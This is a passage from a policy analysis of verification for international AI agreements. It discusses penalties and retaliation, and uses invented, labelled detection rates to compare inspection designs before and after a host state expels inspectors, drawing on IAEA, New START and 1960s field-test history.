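A host can also miss an inspection for reasons beyond its control. In February 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security put two subsidiaries of WuXi Biologics, a Chinese drug manufacturer, on the Unverified List, and the parent company's shares fell by more than a fifth in a day. The company said the pandemic had kept American officials from visiting. That October the bureau checked one subsidiary and took it off the list. An AI agreement should name the acceptable reasons for delay, such as an epidemic, an earthquake or an armed attack, and allow one extension of fixed length. During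 the extension, the host would have to offer a substitute, such as live video of the racks or an extra set of signed chip reports.

Few hosts refuse everything. Iran rejected the best inspectors and Syria withheld particular visas, and a rule that punished only total refusal would have missed both. The PCAOB's three tests are a good model because they define full access in advance, and China would have failed them by redacting a single page. The PCAOB also used each right before declaring itself satisfied. An AI inspectorate could do the same every few months by choosing to inspect a hall that the host had previously restricted, asking to interview a named engineer and requiring a set of logs by a fixed date.

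### Retaliation

Hosts can answer a penalty with one of their own. In late September 2025, the United States extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. In October, China announced broad new controls on rare earth exports. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, each side suspended its measure for a year. The United States needed China's rare earths at least as much as China needed American technology, and an AI agreement between them would start from that mutual dependence.

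China has also punished companies for obeying the Xinjiang law or helping others obey it. In December 2023 it sanctioned Kharon, an American firm that researches supply chains in Xinjiang. In February 2025 it blacklisted PVH, which owns Calvin Klein, after accusing it of boycotting Xinjiang cotton. Companies that carry out an AI agreement's penalties, such as chipmakers that stop deliveries, would need every party to promise not to punish them for it, and would probably need compensation if a party broke that promise.

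Automatic rules are most dangerous when both sides have them. Iran already had such a rule, a 2020 law that would end the extra monitoring if sanctions relief did not come. If a refusal automatically brings sanctions, and sanctions automatically bring a wider refusal, a dispute over one inspector's visa could end the whole agreement without any government choosing to end it.

The agreement therefore needs a way to suspend penalties, but it should be hard to use. The governing body could suspend a penalty for 30 days at a time if three-quarters of its members, excluding the host, voted to do so. Without that majority the penalty would continue, so a single ally could not protect the host. The use of force should never be automatic, because governments can reverse a mistaken trade restriction within a week, but bombing a data centre over a mistaken reading may start a war. *An International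 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* begins its list of enforcement measures with export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and ends it with disrupting the forbidden development "if needed".

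## Comparing four designs before and after an expulsion

Penalties can make an expulsion less likely, but anyone judging an AI agreement also needs to know how much the inspectorate would still detect after one. Nobody has measured this. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), for example, ranks its 28 mechanisms by an informal assessment of their costs and benefits. The example below therefore uses invented numbers to show how the ranking of designs changes when the host expels inspectors, and which of those numbers the ranking depends on.

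### Six assumed detection rates

Suppose that a host breaks the agreement for a full year. Every figure in this table is an assumption.

| Method | Chance of detection in a year | After an expulsion |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by inspectors | 60% | 0 |
| Devices that inspectors read on site | 50% | 0 |
| Devices that report remotely | 40% | 40%, or 0 if the host unplugs them |
| Observation from outside the country | 20% | 20% |
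| Supply records | 25% | 25% |
| Insiders | 30% | 10% |

If the methods fail independently, the chance that at least one detects the violation is 1 minus the product of the chances that each misses it. Visits miss 40 percent of violations and on-site devices miss 50 percent, so together they detect

1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 80 percent

The same calculation gives the results for four designs.

| Design | Methods | Before an expulsion | After an expulsion |
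|---|---|---|---|
| Visit design | Visits, on-site devices | 80% | 0 |
| Remote design | Remote devices, supply records | 55% | 55%, or 25% if unplugged |
| No-entry design | Outside observation, supply records, insiders | 58% | 46% |
| Combined design | All six | 95% | 68%, or 46% if unplugged |

Once the host has unplugged the remote devices, the combined design is left with the same three methods as the no-entry design, so both detect 46 percent. The money spent on visits and devices no longer improves detection.

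### How likely an expulsion has to be

The visit design is still the better choice if an expulsion is unlikely enough. Let *x* be the chance that the host expels the inspectors and keeps them out for the whole year. The visit design then detects 0.8(1 − *x*) of violations, and the no-entry design detects 0.58(1 − *x*) + 0.46*x*. The two are equal when

*x* = 0.22 / 0.68 ≈ 32 percent

The visit design leads by 72 percent to 57 percent when the chance of expulsion is 10 percent, but trails by 40 percent to 52 percent when that chance is 50 percent.

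*x* is the chance that a state expels inspectors when it is cheating or about to cheat. It may be much higher than the chance for states in general, very few of which have ever expelled international inspectors. When North Korea told IAEA inspectors to leave in April 2009, it also said it would reactivate all its nuclear facilities (IAEA, 2009). The earlier example of adverse inference assumed that 70 percent of violators refuse full access. If *x* were also 70 percent, the visit design would detect 24 percent of violations and the no-entry design 50 percent.

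The chance of detection also depends on when the host expels inspectors. If it expelled them halfway through a year-long violation, the visit design would still have had a 55 percent chance of detecting the violation in the first six months. A host that plans ahead would avoid this risk by expelling the inspectors before starting the violation.

### One decision can disable several methods

Wasil and colleagues compare a combination of methods to layers of Swiss cheese, in which each layer covers holes in the others. This works only if the methods fail in different circumstances. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate this with an example of ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten safeguards fail together once in ten billion cases. If they all fail in the same circumstances, they fail together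 10 percent of the time, so ten safeguards give no more protection than one.

A single expulsion can remove seals, cameras and inspectors together, even though a designer might count them as three separate layers. North Korea announced its decision on 14 April 2009. The next day the inspectors took off all their seals and switched off the cameras, and on 16 April they left, according to the IAEA (2009). Much the same had happened in December 2002, when the last two inspectors left and the agency's equipment went into storage, according to UN News' *IAEA inspectors leave DPR of Korea*.

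New START, a 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, lost most of its verification in a similar way. Russia was already blocking inspections when it formally told the United States on 28 February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty. The same day, it stopped sending notifications about its missiles. It also ended its twice-yearly data reports and refused to discuss exchanging measurements from missile tests. The United States withheld its own data in response.

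American satellites and other national technical means kept working. With their help, the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) concluded with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but said Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. The Deep Cuts Commission (2023), a group of arms control experts, had expected that each side could still count the other's missiles and bombers fairly well from outside but would become less confident about warheads over time. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that successive American reports ruled out large-scale violations. An AI inspectorate that lost access might likewise be able to rule out a huge new data centre but not a few thousand misused chips.

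Failures with a common cause are a serious problem even when nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards. The NRC, which regulates American nuclear power plants, looked at risk studies of five plants. On average, such failures, which include faulty maintenance of several backup batteries, accounted for about a third of the estimated frequency of damage to the reactor core, with a range of 12 to 59 percent. Unlike a power plant's engineers, who try to remove common causes, a host that wants to cheat will look for them.

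The error can be large in the AI example. Suppose an expulsion has a 50 percent chance of happening, and that the host would also unplug the remote devices. The combined design then detects 95 percent of violations half the time and 46 percent the other half, an average of 70 percent. A reviewer who averaged each method separately would assume 30 percent for visits, 25 percent for on-site devices, and 20 percent each for remote devices and insiders. Multiplying the miss rates as if the methods failed independently would give a detection rate of 80 percent. Both calculations use the same average for each method, but the second ignores that the methods fail together.

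A reviewer should group the verification methods by which decision by the host state would stop them, then count the groups instead of counting layers, such as the six that Baker and colleagues propose.

### Short violations

The figures so far are for a violation that lasts a year. If the chance of detection is *P* over a year and stays steady, the chance over *t* months is

1 − (1 − *P*)^(*t*/12)

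The table applies this to the combined design, assuming that after an expulsion the host unplugs the remote devices.

| Length of the violation | Before an expulsion | After an expulsion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 39% | 10% |
| 3 months | 53% | 14% |
| 1 year | 95% | 46% |
| 3 years | Over 99.9% | 84% |

A scheme that appears to catch 95 percent of violations would therefore miss most two-month training runs on 5,000 chips, even with inspectors in the country. If the host used 50,000 chips and finished the run in six days, the chance of detection would fall to about 5 percent before an expulsion and 1 percent after it. A hidden data centre that operates for three years is much easier to catch.

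Assuming a steady rate is too pessimistic for some methods. A chip that keeps a permanent count of its operations can reveal a run months later, if inspectors get to read it. Late detection can still support a penalty, though by then the host has the model.

### Changing two assumptions

The rates for outside observation and supply records deserve the most attention, because both methods still work after an expulsion and the evidence for them varies widely.

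The 20 percent rate for observation is a compromise between very different cases. Satellites find most unhidden sites above 10 megawatts but few smaller ones, and a host can keep surveillance aircraft out of its airspace, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. The rate will also fall as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite performance per watt growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that pace, a 4-megawatt site in two years could do the work of a 10-megawatt site today. A reasonable range for observation might be 5 to 50 percent.

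Smuggling estimates give some idea of what supply records miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, or about 45 percent of the median. If finding them took roughly three years and every shipment was equally likely to be found, the chance of detection was about 18 percent a year. It was only 7 percent a year if the highest estimate is correct.

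Cooperation could make supply records much better. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States and China could together track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. That figure is the share of chips found, not the chance of catching a violation. The missing 1.5 percent of 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000, enough for 60 clusters of 5,000. The example therefore tries both 5 and 60 percent as the chance that supply records reveal a violation.

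| Observation | Supply records | No-entry design after an expulsion | Chance of expulsion below which visits are better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 46% | 32% |
| 5% | 25% | 36% | 45% |
| 50% | 25% | 66% | 9% |
| 20% | 5% | 32% | 51% |
| 20% | 60% | 71% | 3% |
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 70% |
| 50% | 60% | 82% | Visits are never better |

The 32 percent threshold therefore depends heavily on the quality of outside information. If that information is poor, visits are worth having even when an expulsion is more likely than not, but if good records are available, visits are the better choice only when an expulsion is very unlikely. Changing these two rates does not help the visit design after the inspectors have been expelled.

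### Misused data centres and hidden ones

The example also treats all violations alike, which makes every design look more effective than it is, because few methods can detect both the misuse of a declared site and a hidden cluster. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the strongest nuclear verification systems had no known major failures, but that an earlier IAEA system built around declared sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

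Suppose, then, that visits and devices can detect only the misuse of declared sites, that outside observation and supply records can detect only hidden clusters, and that insiders can reveal either. With the original rates, an expulsion leaves these chances of detection over a year:

| Design | Misuse of a declared site | Hidden cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Visit design | 0 | 0 |
| Remote design, still connected | 40% | 25% |
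| Remote design, unplugged | 0 | 25% |
| No-entry design | 10% | 46% |
| Combined design, still connected | 46% | 46% |
| Combined design, unplugged | 10% | 46% |

Under the no-entry design, a host that knows these figures will cheat at a declared site, where the chance of detection is 10 percent rather than 46. If the remote devices keep reporting, they raise the combined design's chance of detection from 10 percent to 46. After an expulsion, keeping those devices connected to the outside therefore matters more than any improvement in satellites.

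The visit design is weak by this stricter measure even while inspectors are welcome, because it cannot find a hidden cluster. A right to conduct challenge inspections would help, but only if inspectors learned where to go from a satellite, a supply record or an insider.

### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can test a draft agreement by asking what the inspectorate would still learn after each of the eight measures the host could take.

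| Host measure | Methods it can stop | Question for the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refuse entry | Visits, on-site devices | What new evidence would arrive in the month after the last visit? |
| 2. Reject named people | Expert visits, checks of logs | How many specialists can the host reject before nobody left can recognise a false log? |
| 3. Close sites | Visits, on-site devices | Does the text define full access hall by hall, and does a closed hall start a deadline? |
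| 4. Remove or disconnect devices | Both kinds of device | How soon would the inspectorate know, and how much could the chips compute after that? |
| 5. Outlaw the information | Supply records, insiders, remote reports | Which copies are already abroad, and how old is the newest? |
| 6. Prosecute investigators | Visits, interviews, private audits | Who does the work without full immunity, and are any of them the host's own citizens? |
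| 7. Prosecute sources | Insiders | Does the estimate still count on people who live in the host state? |
| 8. End the mandate | Everything the inspectorate runs | Who can end it, and what continues if governments can't agree? |

The reviewer should then consider the host taking several measures at once, since it can. If the host refuses entry, disconnects the devices and arrests an engineer on the same day, the inspectorate still has its satellite images, the records it has already copied and whatever people abroad can tell it. The draft should estimate the chance of detection for that day, separately for declared and hidden sites and for the shortest violation that matters. It should also identify who made each estimate and cite the evidence used.

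Another useful measure besides a probability is the largest violation that could escape detection. The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, roughly estimated this for secret nuclear weapons stockpiles and production efforts. For an AI agreement, the equivalent is the largest number of chips that could run a forbidden job unnoticed for two months. Negotiators can compare that number directly with the limit they want to enforce.

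### Rehearsing an expulsion

Governments could replace some of these guesses with measurements. In the early 1960s, the State Department's *Report of the Inspection Study Group* concluded that nobody could set minimum requirements for inspection without field tests. It called for inspectors to test their equipment and techniques separately and together.

In the summer of 1967, the United States ran such a test at four nuclear weapons plants. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Final Report on FT-34* describes how inspection teams of different sizes, with different levels of access, monitored the destruction of 40 real nuclear weapons and 32 fakes. In a memo that November, the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plants, noted that inspectors sometimes misjudged which weapons were real even when they could take X-rays (AEC 1967). Aftergood's *Once Upon a Time the US Led the World*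 reports that the test also exposed weaknesses in the protection of classified information. The planners probably could not have learned from a diagram that more access would reveal secrets without always giving the right answer.

Britain and the United States held another exercise, First Look, in southern England from June to September 1968. A minister told Parliament that they tested ways of checking limits on conventional forces, and that observers came from NATO allies and from countries at the disarmament talks in Geneva (Hansard 1968). Neither exercise seems to have tested what inspectors could still work out after losing access.

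An AI rehearsal could add that step:

1. Companies in two or more countries lend clusters for several months. Organisers secretly draw lots to decide which clusters will run a forbidden job and which will do only declared work.
2. Inspectors visit, read their devices and question staff as the agreement would allow.
3. On a date the inspectors don't know, the organisers cancel their passes, disconnect some of the devices and tell staff to stop talking.
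4. Every week after that, the inspectors write down the chance that each cluster is breaking the rules, using only the evidence that still reaches them.
5. The organisers compare these estimates with the truth, then repeat the exercise with a different combination of the eight measures.

Clusters that do only declared work are essential for measuring false accusations, since a team that accuses everyone will catch every violation. The fake weapons served a similar purpose in 1967. Weekly estimates would also show how fast knowledge goes out of date, which a single verdict at the end would not.

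The exercise would need many trials. If inspectors caught 9 of 20 forbidden jobs, the measured detection rate would be 45 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 66 percent. Narrowing that to about ten points either way would take roughly 100 jobs. Most could be small and short, since testing whether a power meter or network tap detects an undeclared job doesn't require 5,000 chips. Testing whether analysts can find hidden clusters would take a separate exercise, in which they searched satellite images and sales records for real data centres whose locations the organisers had withheld.

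Wasil et al. and Baker et al. both call for red teams, which deliberately try to defeat a verification scheme. Here, the companies' engineers should serve as the red team, with a prize for every job they hide. Even so, they would probably have less time and skill than a state's intelligence service, so the measured detection rates would be upper estimates.

A rehearsal would reveal little about how likely a government is to expel inspectors in a real dispute. It would also reveal little about whether insiders would report a real violation, because an employee who reports a pretend one doesn't face the prison sentence that reporting a real one might bring.
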